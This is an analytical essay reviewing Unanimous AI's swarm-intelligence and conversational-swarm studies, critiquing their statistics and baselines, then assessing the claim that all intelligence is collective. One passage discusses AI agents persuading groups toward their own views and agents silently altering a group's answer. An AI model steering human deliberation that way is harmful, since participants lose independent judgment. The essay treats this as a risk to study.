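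Some of the company's sports studies do cover a fixed series of games and compare the swarm's predictions with betting odds. Magoulas describes one in which a human swarm predicted 238 professional basketball games 5% more accurately than the odds. Odds are a demanding baseline because they combine the judgments of many people with money at stake. But beating them doesn't show whether the swarm beat a poll of its own members.

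### How much of the gain comes from interaction

Four of the studies give enough figures to divide the gain over the average member into the part that simple combination achieves and the part that the swarm adds:

| | Average member | Answers combined | Human swarm | Share of the gain from combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (correct) | 76% | 80% | 84% | 50% |
| Market forecasts (correct) | 56.6% | 66.2% | 77.0% | 47% |
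| Reading faces (correct) | 68.5% | 80.7% | 84.7% | 75% |
| Magoulas's questions (average error) | 15.7 points | 9.9 points | 9.0 points | 86% |

The swarm is ahead in every row, so the published results favour it over simple combination. But the last step doesn't measure the effect of interaction alone, because in all four studies the members were answering for the second time when they answered as a swarm. The X-ray, market and face studies at least compare the same people on the same questions. The sweater study also changed the procedure, the fruit study used calculated votes, and the Oscar forecasts compared different people.

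To isolate the effect of interaction, a test would collect everyone's first answer and then assign groups at random. Half would use the puck, and the other half would answer again alone and have their second answers combined. Joshua Becker and colleagues included a control of this kind in their 2017 experiment on estimates, and the average guess of people who revised alone didn't improve. That gives some reason to think second answers explain little of the swarms' lead, but reading a scan is a very different task from guessing the number of candies in a jar.

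The company would also have to run some swarms with everyone's pull weighted equally, to separate the effect of watching the puck from the effect of its secret weighting formula. None of these studies included either control. In the X-ray study, no radiologist took more than a minute to read an X-ray alone, so a second solo reading of all 50 would have taken each of them less than an hour.

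## Group conversations linked by AI agents: how they work and how well

People who pull on a puck can show how strongly they favour an answer, but not why. In 2023 Unanimous AI introduced the conversational swarm, which lets members give their reasons. The company now also sells the method as Hyperchat AI, on a platform called Thinkscape.

In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) connected 81 American voters from one political party to discuss presidential candidates by text. Within six minutes, the voters had settled on a favourite and given more than 200 reasons for supporting that candidate. The session showed that a large group could hold such a conversation, but it could not show whether the group judged well because the question had no correct answer.

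### Small rooms with an AI messenger in each

Large groups are bad at conversation. In a four-minute conversation with equal turns, each person would get about seven seconds to speak in a group of 35, compared with 48 seconds in a group of five. People in a chatroom can all type at once, but then nobody can read and answer everything. Thinkscape therefore divides a group into rooms of 4 to 7 people.

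Separate rooms create another problem, because an insight in one room doesn't reach the others. Thinkscape therefore puts a surrogate agent, run by a language model, in every room. The agent follows the discussion, picks out the main arguments and sends them to the agents in other rooms, which post them in the first person as if another member had thought of them.

Rosenberg takes the idea from schools of fish. A fish senses its neighbours' movements through its lateral line, an organ along its sides. Each fish responds to a slightly different, overlapping set of neighbours, so a turn at one edge can spread through the whole school. People can't follow several conversations at once, so the AI agents pass information between groups.

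In the earliest version, each agent passed arguments to a neighbouring room. Later versions can send an argument from any room to any other, so the software has to choose which ones to send. *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues) describes a Deliberative Matching Engine that makes this choice. It records every argument each room has heard and the room's prevailing opinion. From the arguments new to a room, it selects the one most likely to challenge that opinion. If most people in a room expect the Minnesota Timberwolves to win comfortably, their agent will probably post another room's reason to doubt it. The members may change their minds or explain why the argument is wrong, and the agents can then pass their reply to other rooms.

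This rule makes it harder for the people in a room to agree too early. But it also means the arguments they hear don't reflect what the whole group thinks. If 25 out of 30 people favour one team for good reasons, people in most rooms will still hear the case for the other. The published tests don't compare the matching engine with one that passes on arguments at random, so they can't show whether the selection helps.

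### How the software turns talk into a forecast

A conversation doesn't produce a number by itself. In the basketball study, a language model read each person's messages and estimated which team they favoured and how strongly, taking into account how they reacted when someone challenged them. It then divided each person's support among four options, which were to risk either 10 or 20 points on team A or on team B. The collective forecast is

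(−2 × A₂₀) + (−1 × A₁₀) + (1 × B₁₀) + (2 × B₂₀),

where A₂₀ is the share of the group's support that goes to risking 20 points on team A, and so on. A negative result means the group picks A, and a positive one means it picks B. A result between −0.08 and 0.08 counts as a toss-up.

A confident minority can therefore beat a cautious majority. Suppose 15 people would risk 10 points on team A and 12 would risk 20 points on team B. The forecast is (−15 + 24)/27, or 0.33, so the group picks B. Giving confident people more weight makes sense if they are right more often. But the model infers confidence from what people write, so someone who argues fluently may count for more than someone who knows more but types less. In the chatroom experiment by Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. Rosenberg and colleagues could have checked the model's inferences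 by asking everyone for a final answer, but they don't report doing so.

AI has much more influence in a conversational swarm than in the original puck swarm, where the server added up people's pulls. It carries arguments between rooms, selects which ones each room receives and scores how convinced people sound. A mistake in any of these tasks can change the group's answer without its members noticing. AI's larger role also makes "artificial intelligence" a fairer label for a conversational swarm than for a puck swarm, even when people supply all the arguments.

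The basketball groups also saw a live graph of support for each option, which covered their own room at first, then two or three rooms, and finally everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that this gradual widening limits social influence. But by the end, members could see the average of the whole group, the kind of information that made the Zurich students' guesses more alike without making the group significantly more accurate.

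### An IQ of 128

The company's largest reported gain over a vote comes from an intelligence test. In 2024, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues gave groups of about 35 people the 36 puzzles of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices (*Towards Collective Superintelligence*). Each puzzle shows a visual pattern with a missing piece and offers eight possible pieces. Each group worked in seven rooms of five and had up to four minutes per puzzle. Another 35 people took the test alone.

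| | Correct | "IQ" |
|---|---|---|
| Average person alone | 45.7% | 100 |
| Simulated vote | 64.1% | 115 |
| Conversational swarm | 80.5% | 128 |

The IQ figures come from the standard formula

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average individual score) / standard deviation of individual scores.

The groups scored 34.8 percentage points above the average individual. The standard deviation was 18.6 points, so the difference was 34.8/18.6 = 1.87 standard deviations, and 15 × 1.87 is 28.

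"IQ 128" expresses the gap between the groups' scores and those of 35 paid online participants, whose average Rosenberg and colleagues set at 100. It also depends on how much those 35 people's scores varied. If the standard deviation of their test scores had been 15 points, the groups' same scores would have given them an IQ of 135. A group that solved every puzzle would have scored only 144 on the scale the researchers used.

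The percentages are more informative. The average group scored higher than each of the 35 people who took the test alone. This supports Rosenberg's claim that a group can exceed its members' abilities, although those 35 people weren't members of the groups. One advantage of using different people is that the groups hadn't already seen the puzzles, whereas the puck swarms usually had. But a person working alone for a small fee can hurry through a hard puzzle, while a group may keep discussing it until time runs out.

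The simulated vote gained 18.4 points, just over half of the conversational swarms' 34.8-point gain. For this vote, a computer repeatedly drew people at random from the 35 solo testers and put them in six groups of five or six. The most popular answer in each group became that group's answer, and the most popular answer among the groups became the final one. The conversational swarms' lead over this vote was statistically significant (p = 0.008).

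Voting in two stages discards information, because a 3–2 split in a room counts as much as 5–0. If 35 people answer a question with two options, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a single majority vote is right about 89% of the time. If they first vote in seven rooms of five and the rooms then vote, this falls to about 85%. The vote on the Raven's puzzles had eight options and very small groups, so ties must also have been common. A single vote among all 35 people would have been a simpler and perhaps stronger baseline.

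A more serious gap is that no groups discussed the puzzles without AI agents. Once somebody explains the rule behind a Raven's pattern, others can check it, so ordinary discussion should help a great deal, as it does with anagrams. On the harder half of the test, individuals were right 29.5% of the time and the conversational swarms 70.1%. Some of the individuals' correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If people who couldn't solve a puzzle picked one of the eight pieces at random, about 19% of people actually solved each one. A room of five would then contain at least one solver 66% of the time. If it used the solver's answer when it had one and guessed otherwise, it would score 70%.

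That is as good as the linked groups of 35. The calculation overestimates how well a single room would do, because it treats the puzzles as equally hard and assumes that a solver always convinces the others. But it shows that small-group discussion could explain much of the gain, even without agents passing messages between rooms. Seven unlinked rooms that talked and then voted would probably do better than one, and comparing them with the linked groups would isolate what the agents add.

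Rosenberg and colleagues describe a group changing its mind on one puzzle. Most of the early support went to a wrong answer, so a vote at the start would have picked the wrong answer. The right one took the lead only after about 90 seconds. They also traced how the agents carried arguments for a correct answer into rooms where nobody had yet suggested it. The links could help groups in this way, but we can't tell from a few chosen puzzles how often they do.

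A 2019 test of puck swarms on Raven's puzzles found a gain of 14 IQ points, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that groups in conversation gained twice as much. The simulated vote gained 15 points without any interaction. Neither comparison with the 2019 test is exact, because the two studies used different people.

### Gumballs and fantasy football

The gumball study also compared a conversational swarm with a poll. The 241 participants looked at a photograph of the jar and chose from ten possible numbers, both in a survey and while talking in 47 rooms. The average individual was off by 55% and the average of the survey answers by 25%, while the conversational swarm was off by 12%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the swarm's advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

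But the test used only one jar, so a large sample of people can show how precisely this group estimated that jar, but not how often the method would beat a survey on other jars. If a conversational swarm and a survey were equally good, the swarm would still come closer on half of all jars. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, was off by 42%, but that doesn't show how well current models would do.

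Choosing a fantasy football team is a more complex problem, because spending more on one player leaves less for the others. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) asked 25 to 30 fans a week to fill five positions within a fixed budget, first alone and then as a conversational swarm. Over 11 weeks, the swarm's players scored an average of 86.8 points, compared with 77.2 for the median individual's players and 74.2 for a team of the most popular choices.

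The crowd's team did worse than the median individual's, which makes it a poor baseline. Rosenberg and colleagues built it by taking the most popular player in each position separately. This can produce a team that no participant would have chosen, because it mixes expensive players from different people's plans. In two of the weeks, the team exceeded the budget and the researchers had to replace players. Choosing the affordable team with the most overall support would have been a better way to combine the surveys.

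The swarm's lead over the median individual is more convincing (p = 0.020), although the swarm again had the benefit of a second attempt. It beat 66% of the individual teams, which is well short of outperforming all the individual participants.

### Betting on baseball and basketball

Forecasting sports has a clear advantage over estimating the contents of a single jar, because a season has many games and bookmakers publish odds for all of them. In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked groups of 20 to 25 fans to predict 59 baseball games. The groups spent five minutes on each game, discussing who would win and by how many runs. A combined forecast counted as high confidence if it was a win by at least 1.5 runs, a standard line in baseball betting.

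The study's headline result is that 78% of the high-confidence picks were right. The full results, which follow from the percentages that Schumann and colleagues give, are less impressive:

| | Busier conversation than average | Quieter conversation than average | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 14 of 16 | 7 of 11 | 21 of 27 |
| Low confidence | 4 of 13 | 9 of 19 | 13 of 32 |
| All picks | 18 of 29 | 16 of 30 | 34 of 59 |

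Based on the betting odds, the high-confidence picks had an average 57% chance of winning and the low-confidence picks 53%. At those odds, about 32 of the 59 picks, or 55%, would be expected to win. The groups got 34 right, or 58%. Forecasts no better than the odds would get at least 34 right nearly 40% of the time.

The gap between high-confidence and low-confidence picks is hard to attribute to chance, so the strength of a group's forecast may help separate its better picks from its worse ones. But part of the gap comes from low-confidence picks doing worse than the odds implied. Schumann and colleagues suggest betting against such picks, theorising that these groups had no good arguments and fell back on a bias towards favourites. Bad luck is a simpler explanation, since picks with a 53% chance of winning would produce 13 or fewer wins out of 32 about one time in nine.

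Schumann and colleagues also credit vigorous discussion for the best results, because high-confidence picks were more accurate after busy conversations. But low-confidence picks were less accurate after busy conversations, which they attribute to groups that argued hard and still couldn't agree. Because they have an explanation for either direction, the pattern is weak evidence that talking helped. Across all the games, 62% of picks were correct after busy conversations and 53% after quiet ones, a difference of two or three games. The study reports no individual forecasts, so there is no way to tell from it whether the groups did better than a vote of their own members.

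In the basketball study, published in 2026, groups of 25 to 30 fans had the harder task of predicting winners "against the spread", a handicap bookmakers set so that each side has roughly an even chance. If a team is favored by five points, a bet on it pays only if it wins by more than five. The groups discussed 56 games and called six of them toss-ups. They predicted 31 of the other 50 correctly, or 62%.

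Random guessing would do at least as well 5.9% of the time (a one-sided test), so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the groups' accuracy is about 48% to 74%. A bettor who staked $100 on every pick would have made $918, but the method could have no advantage.

Rosenberg and colleagues then removed the 12 games with the least conversation per person. The groups had picked 26 of the other 38 games correctly (68%), significantly better than chance (p = 0.017). The researchers don't report choosing this cut-off in advance, and the baseball study had split its games at the average instead. The groups picked only five of the 12 removed games correctly. But if the amount of conversation made no difference, 12 games drawn at random from the 50 would include five or fewer correct picks about 9% of the time.

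Unlike the baseball fans, the basketball fans each made a private prediction before the discussion. Rosenberg and colleagues use these predictions to show that the groups did better than 36 of the 43 most frequent participants, who averaged 52% accuracy. They don't report how often the majority of the private predictions was right, though they have the data to calculate it. If 27 people are each right 52% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 58% of the time, which is only two fewer correct predictions in 50 games than the conversational swarm made. Correlated errors would probably lower that figure.

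They compare the groups instead with Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. They write that Polymarket's traders picked the right side in 54.8% of "the same set of 50 NBA games", and Unanimous AI's *New Study* (2026) repeats that the figure is for those games. But 54.8% isn't possible with 50 picks, since 27 correct would be 54% and 28 would be 56%. No number of correct picks out of 38 gives 54.8% either, but 23 out of 42 does, so Polymarket may have had usable data for only some of the games.

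The statistical test compares the groups' 68.4% accuracy on the 38 games with more conversation to Polymarket's 54.8%. The groups' figure excludes the games on which they did worst, while Polymarket's may still include them. Even so, the p-value is 0.062. On all 50 games, the groups made 31 correct picks, which gives a p-value of about 0.19 when tested against a rate of 54.8%. Unanimous AI's *We've Been Busy* (2026) nevertheless describes the lead of 62% to 55% as "statistically significant".

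Together, the baseball and basketball groups made 65 correct picks out of 109, while the odds implied about 57. Chance alone would produce a result that good about 8% of the time. The forecasts are some evidence for the method, and a few more seasons would settle whether these groups can beat the bookmakers. To show that the agents are the reason, the researchers would also need to score the members' own votes and some ordinary group chats.

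### What people liked and what the researchers measured

Some studies of conversational swarms asked participants for their opinions of the method instead of testing its answers. *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* (2025) reports one such study, by Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues working with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, including Anita Woolley, who studies why some teams perform better than others. Two groups of about 75 people were told to imagine that their company had an unwanted stock of traffic cones or toilet plungers, and to think of new products to make from them. Each group spent 12 minutes on one item in a single chatroom and 12 minutes on the other in 15 linked rooms. One group started with the chatroom and the other with the linked rooms, so practice or fatigue shouldn't have favoured either method.

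Of the 147 people who completed a survey afterwards, 75% preferred the linked rooms overall. Majorities of 66% to 88% also chose them on each of six other questions, such as which method was more productive, which made them feel more heard and which "surfaced better answers". All seven results were statistically significant.

But these results measure preference. The study didn't count the ideas or have their quality rated by people who didn't know which method was used. People can feel productive while repeating one another's suggestions. In Carnegie Mellon's own account, *Using Principles of Swarm Intelligence, Study Compared Platforms That Allow Brainstorming*, Miller sensibly claims only that participants preferred the platform.

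The study compared the linked rooms with a single chatroom of 75 people, where messages scroll past faster than anyone can answer them, so almost any way of dividing the group would feel better. It didn't compare them with 15 unlinked chatrooms of five. An earlier study with the same limitation found that people in groups of 48 contributed 51% more content in linked rooms than in a single chat, and that the gap between the most and least talkative members was smaller. Wider participation is valuable in a meeting, but it isn't evidence of better decisions.

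A 2024 study added "Infobots", AI agents that supplied facts during the discussion, to conversational swarms choosing fantasy baseball teams. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Conversational Swarms of Humans and AI Agents enable Hybrid Collaborative Decision-making*, 85% of participants agreed that the Infobot's information had made their decisions stronger. However, the sessions with Infobots scored only slightly higher, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In its 2026 publicity, Unanimous AI cites the participants' approval but not the scores.

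### Agents that join the argument

In the IQ and brainstorming studies, the surrogate agents passed on only what people had said. The company has since added agents that make their own arguments. In June 2026, Unanimous AI (2026) announced a 40-minute debate about the football World Cup among 44 fans and 11 such agents, and called it the first real-time meeting of a large group of people and AI agents. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as taking part, because the Infobots had already joined group discussions two years earlier. VentureBeat's *I asked an AI swarm to fill out a March Madness bracket* describes the Infobot study as the first test of the hybrid technique.

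The group named Spain as the most likely winner, followed by France, Argentina and England. Spain won, and the other three were the remaining semi-finalists. But this is one tournament, and prediction markets already had Spain and France close together at the top. The company didn't report a forecast from the same fans without the agents, or from the agents alone, so the result doesn't show that their collaboration made the forecast accurate.

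By August, Unanimous AI (2026) was crediting a World Cup study with 80 people and 20 agents with having predicted Germany's early exit. It did not explain how this study related to the June session. The June announcement contains no such prediction and lists Germany among the teams that received "meaningful consideration" as possible winners.

The same August post reports a more useful test, the study in which Schumann, Bader and colleagues put web-searching agents into small groups of baseball fans. According to the company, adding the agents raised forecasting accuracy by 18% (p = 0.006) when the people had basic forecasting skill. This is the company's best evidence so far that an agent can improve a discussion, because it compares groups with and without one. But the agents' contribution was new information, and people might have gained as much by searching the web themselves for a few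 minutes.

Agents that argue could also pull a group towards their own view. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI can be more persuasive than skilled and highly motivated people. An agent this persuasive would help a group more than a well-informed member could if its information were good, but would do more damage than a mistaken member if it were wrong, especially if copies of it posted the same mistake in every room.

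### Other ways to put AI into a discussion

Every accuracy result for conversational swarms described here comes from a study co-written by Unanimous AI employees. Some of these studies also have Carnegie Mellon co-authors, but no outside team seems to have published its own test. Outside researchers have studied other forms of AI-mediated deliberation, in which software helps people exchange views or reach a decision.

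The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Each member of a small group writes their view on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

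Members of a Habermas Machine group don't talk to one another, so the software writes the text they react to. In a conversational swarm, members do talk to one another, and the software decides which arguments to pass on. Their aims also differ, since a statement that everyone accepts can be a success on a question of values, but a group betting on a basketball game has to pick the winning team.

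Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, tested something closer to the company's debating agents. In a preregistered experiment, 221 people took part in nine discussion threads, some with people only and others with AI agents. The agents made the conversations more responsive, and fewer contributions went unanswered. People also expressed a wider range of ideas when agents were present, although the agents' own contributions were less varied than human conversation. These results give some independent support to the claim that an agent can enliven a discussion, but they don't show that the discussion reaches better answers. The sample is also small, because people in the same thread influence one another and there were only nine threads.

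For forecasting, the strongest competitor to linked group conversations may be an AI model working alone. NYU Stern describes a tournament in which people and AI models predicted which of two Kickstarter projects would do better. The best model was right nearly four times out of five, and the best person about three times out of five. Neither averaging a crowd's predictions nor teaming people with AI beat the best model.

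Skilled people can still compete with AI systems at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points per question.

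The participants in the baseball and basketball studies were ordinary fans paid about $6.50 a session. Neither study includes forecasts from an AI model working alone. A model could make these before each game at little cost, and without them for comparison, a buyer can't tell whether it is worth bringing 25 people together for five minutes a game.

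## The argument that all intelligence is collective

The 25 basketball fans in linked chatrooms are a group, and to Falandays and colleagues each fan's brain is one too. They call their case an argument by elimination, and it has five steps:

1. Insect colonies, animal bodies, brains, small groups of people, cultures and evolving species all behave adaptively.
2. In each case, the behaviour comes from interacting parts that have only local information.
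3. Those interactions, some cooperative and some competitive, do most of the work of explaining the behaviour.
4. Little is then left for the term "individual intelligence" to describe.
5. One category that covers every case is more economical than two, and it encourages researchers in different fields to share their methods.

They set four conditions for a collective intelligence. There must be a group of individuals, the individuals must be able to interact, their interactions must lead the group to organise itself, and the resulting behaviour must be adaptive for the group. The members don't have to be related or even friendly. Marching locusts, for example, may keep moving partly because each one tries to eat the locust in front and avoid being eaten by the one behind, yet the march can take the swarm to better feeding grounds.

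Falandays and colleagues call their claim pragmatic, so it fails if thinking of bodies and brains as collectives explains no more than the alternatives do. Pointing out that individual people exist doesn't refute it.

### Mindless parts and clever parts

AI researchers had a similar idea much earlier. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell based the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, on the bureaucracies that Simon had studied. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as made up of many small, mindless agents. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder switches on other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it down. Since none of the agents is intelligent, the theory can explain intelligence without assuming it.

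The biologist Michael Levin thinks the parts of living things have some intelligence of their own. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) complain that biologists describe what cells and proteins are for but deny that this commits them to talking about purposes. Dennett had long argued that we may treat something as having goals if doing so helps us predict it.

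McMillen and Levin (2024) apply this approach to groups of cells in *Collective intelligence*. They use the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. They see no sharp distinction between a swarm and a brain, but they don't claim that cells are conscious or think as well as people do.

Levin's *Bioelectric networks* (2023) gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food. The rat's skin cells touch the lever and its gut cells absorb the food, so no single cell has both experiences, and the memory that links them belongs to the whole rat. That is true, but it doesn't show that the cells are agents, since a car's top speed also belongs to the whole car and its parts aren't agents.

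Levin (2022) writes in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that all known cognitive agents are collective intelligences because they have parts, and that in living things the parts are agents too. The claim that every thinker has parts is hard to deny but tells us very little. Whether a liver cell or a neuron is an agent is a real question about biology, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer.

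Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a computing researcher at Google, argues in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that life and intelligence are both forms of computation, and that both grow more complex when simpler systems merge into a larger one. The standard example is mitochondria, which supply cells with energy and descend from bacteria that moved into other cells.

### Tadpoles that repair their faces

Much of the evidence about bodies comes from Levin's laboratory. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg and colleagues produced frog tadpoles whose facial organs were in the wrong places. As the tadpoles grew, the organs moved along unusual paths towards their normal positions. If each organ had moved a preset distance, the adult's face would have been as disordered as the tadpole's.

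This fits James's definition well, but *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (2025) notes that earlier research left unclear how the tadpoles detect a defect or start to correct it. A thermostat also reaches the same temperature from different starting points. Cells might repair a face using feedback not much more complicated than a thermostat's, by moving until they sense the right neighbours.

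In 2013 Douglas Blackiston and Levin grafted extra eyes onto tadpoles' tails. Some of the grafts grew an optic nerve towards the stomach or the spinal cord. Falandays and colleagues report that the few tadpoles whose nerve ended at the spinal cord could see with the grafted eye, since they learned a task that depended on light.

The test needs careful controls because tadpoles can sense light without eyes. *Albino Xenopus laevis tadpoles prefer dark environments compared to wild type* cites the same 2013 experiment as evidence that eyeless tadpoles respond to changes in the colour of light, perhaps through the pineal gland in the brain. In a follow-up study, *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning* (2017), tadpoles that learned the task received half as many punishments in the last training session as in the first, while the rate for non-learners stayed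 the same. Part of that difference is to be expected, because an animal that learns to avoid punishment will receive less of it.

Even if the tadpoles see with their tails, the learning probably happens in their brains. The experiment is then good evidence that a brain can use signals from an unexpected place, but weaker evidence that the rest of the body is intelligent.

McMillen and Levin give a better example of a decision among body cells. When researchers disturbed the electrical state of certain "instructor" cells in tadpoles, the animals' pigment cells multiplied and spread as they do in skin cancer. A treatment might affect 70% of the tadpoles, but within any one tadpole either every pigment cell changed or none did. If each cell had changed independently with a 70% chance, then even with just ten pigment cells per tadpole, all ten would have changed in about 3% of tadpoles, and nearly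 all the rest would have had a mixture.

So the cells don't decide separately. But they could agree because they all receive the same signal, without influencing one another. The most helpful evidence comes from a later experiment, in which researchers used a computer model to find a combination of treatments that produced the first partly affected tadpoles. Researchers can use this ability to break the agreement to find out what normally produces it.

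### Brain cells that play Pong

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues grew human and rodent brain cells on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrodes stimulated one part of the culture according to the ball's position, and activity in another part moved the paddle. The culture received a predictable signal after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss. Its play improved in as little as five minutes.

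Nobody had designed a neural circuit for Pong, so the result is good evidence that neurons can organise themselves around a task. But Kagan and colleagues chose which cells would sense the ball, which would move the paddle and what feedback would follow a miss. Following a ball is also a small part of what brains do, and a flat culture lacks most of a brain's structure. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of a person's planning or language comes from self-organisation and how much from evolved structure.

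Falandays and colleagues also describe a 2021 simulation of a network in which each node regulates only its own activity, keeping it near a target. An overstimulated node fires, passing energy to its neighbours, which adjust their connections to use it. When the researchers fed in sentences from an artificial grammar, the network's activity came to reflect the class and position of each word. When the input stopped, the network produced a pattern resembling the one for the most likely next word. Nodes that regulate only themselves can evidently produce something like prediction together, though real neurons may not do it this way.

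### Competition, cross-talk and drifting codes

Falandays and colleagues give three arguments against a possible objection that, even if brains evolved from loose collections of cells, they have become so unified that it is better to think of them as computers.

One argument against the computer view of the brain is that neurons never stopped competing. A developing brain overproduces neurons, then prunes them as they compete for input. In adults, groups of neurons that support different interpretations inhibit one another, as when someone looks at a drawing that could be seen as a duck or a rabbit. This is well established, but it doesn't count against the computer view, since programs also let options compete, as when a chess program compares thousands of moves and discards nearly all of them.

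Another argument that all intelligence is collective comes from cross-talk between brain regions. Areas that neuroscientists once associated with a single function, such as vision or language, take part in many, and they form temporary networks that may last for milliseconds or minutes. If a central executive chose the right network for each task, it would already have to understand the task, and we would then need to explain its intelligence. Philosophers call this imaginary little person in the head a homunculus.

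The homunculus argument works against a controller that understands everything, but a central controller can be much simpler. An engine's control unit sets the fuel supply without understanding driving. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* describes experiments in which a rodent freezes when researchers stimulate neurons in its amygdala. One small circuit can therefore trigger a whole-body response, though the article argues that explaining behaviour this way has limits. The best defence of the collective view is that triggering a behaviour artificially doesn't show how the brain normally selects it. The brain may well be more centralised for some behaviours than for others.

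Their last argument is that neural codes drift. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues recorded neurons in a brain area involved in navigation while rodents ran a T-shaped maze over many days. The animals stayed good at the maze, but the neurons' responses changed dramatically. Falandays and colleagues find it implausible that a brain would represent the world in a code it had to keep relearning, and suggest that neurons control action without representing anything.

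But a code can change and still be readable. Suppose cell A fires ten times for a left turn and cell B fires ten times for a right turn. A circuit that subtracts B's count from A's gets +10 for left and −10 for right. If the two cells later swap roles and the circuit swaps its plus and minus signs, its output for each turn stays the same. In 2020 Michael Rule and colleagues tested a more realistic version of this idea on recordings from the same brain area in mice. A fixed readout gradually lost accuracy as the code drifted, but a readout adjusted with changes small enough for real synapses to make stayed accurate over many days. Drift is therefore compatible with representation, and the brain may keep updating both the code and how it reads the code.

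### When a part is an agent

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a test for whether a living thing could have goals of its own. It passes if it could maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment, and fails if it works only in one particular position within something larger. Many cells pass, as do most organisms and many insect colonies. Genes, tissues and organs generally fail, as do some highly specialised cells, such as long motor neurons. Bourrat and Barron say that attributing to a part a goal that belongs only to the whole is a form of the "metonymic fallacy".

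Their test is for living things, but applying it more widely separates systems that the word "collective" lumps together:

| | Do its parts interact? | Could the parts sustain themselves? | Could the whole sustain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Yes | For a while, but workers seldom reproduce | Yes |
| Human body | Yes | Many cells could | Yes |
| Brain | Yes | Many neurons couldn't | No |
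| Conversational swarm | Yes | Yes, they are people | No |
| Artificial neural network | Yes | No | No |

By this test, a brain is closer to an artificial neural network than to a bee colony, which is a problem for anyone who thinks brains are intelligent because their parts are agents. Levin's best reply is that surviving alone and solving problems are different abilities. For example, a patient who depends on a ventilator can still do a crossword. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) avoids an absolute threshold for agency by comparing how agent-like a whole is with how agent-like its parts are.

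Bourrat and Barron accept some talk of goals. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood is much quicker than describing every muscle fibre, and guessing at a purpose can suggest experiments. But the shorthand can mislead. Biologists once thought a worker bee's role was to serve the queen, so they overlooked how much the workers control her. A pragmatic defence of calling all intelligence collective runs the same risk, since a convenient description can still point researchers in the wrong direction.

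### Critics of cognition in cells

Other critics reject the whole approach. DiFrisco and Gawne's *Biological agency* argues against the idea that all organisms have a kind of agency that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain, calling it "theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology". In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball replied that their target was too broad. His reply has some force against applying their argument here, because Falandays and colleagues attribute the collective behaviour they describe to ordinary mechanisms and natural selection.

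*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) answers three more specific objections. One comes from the philosopher Fred Adams, who says researchers who find "memory" or "decisions" in cells are stretching the words. He thinks real cognition needs representations, which can be about something and can be wrong. Chis-Ciure and Levin point to flatworms, in which an electrical pattern determines how many heads a worm will regrow if cut. The pattern can specify a different number of heads than the worm has now, so it seems to store a plan for a situation that hasn't arisen.

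That is a good answer to the complaint that cells respond only to the present, but it is less clear that the pattern represents anything in Adams's sense. A washing machine's dial also sets what will happen later, and few people would say that the machine thinks about those later steps. Defenders would need to show what calling the pattern a representation adds to a description of the electrical signals and their effects, such as a successful prediction that other biologists would have missed.

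Ignacio Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments on learning in single-celled organisms and found clear limits and some failures to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that this work is difficult and welcome the correction. The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to identifying a function such as memory in distant species without considering how it evolved in each. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that such labels are justified by the discoveries they lead to. Those discoveries may justify using a label as a research tool, but they don't show whether the two species have the same ability, which is Figdor's question.

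Scientific American describes how Levin trained flatworms to cross a rough patch for pieces of liver, cut off their heads and waited two weeks for new ones to grow. The regrown worms learned to reach food in a rough dish faster than worms that had trained in a smooth one. If the result is right, some trace of the training survived outside the brain. This would widen the range of cells known to store information, whether or not those cells count as intelligent.

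### Whether the claim rules anything out

Under the four conditions, not every system with interacting parts is a collective intelligence. Water molecules interact but don't behave adaptively, and a hurricane organises itself, but its behaviour doesn't benefit it.

But the requirement of adaptive behaviour excludes them, and that requirement is already close to a definition of intelligence. An adaptive system can fail to be collective only if it has no interacting parts or if something else organises them. A firm whose owner makes every decision doesn't organise itself, so it fails the third condition, but the owner's brain still counts as a collective. The search for an exception always leads to another brain or organism, and those are the cases in dispute.

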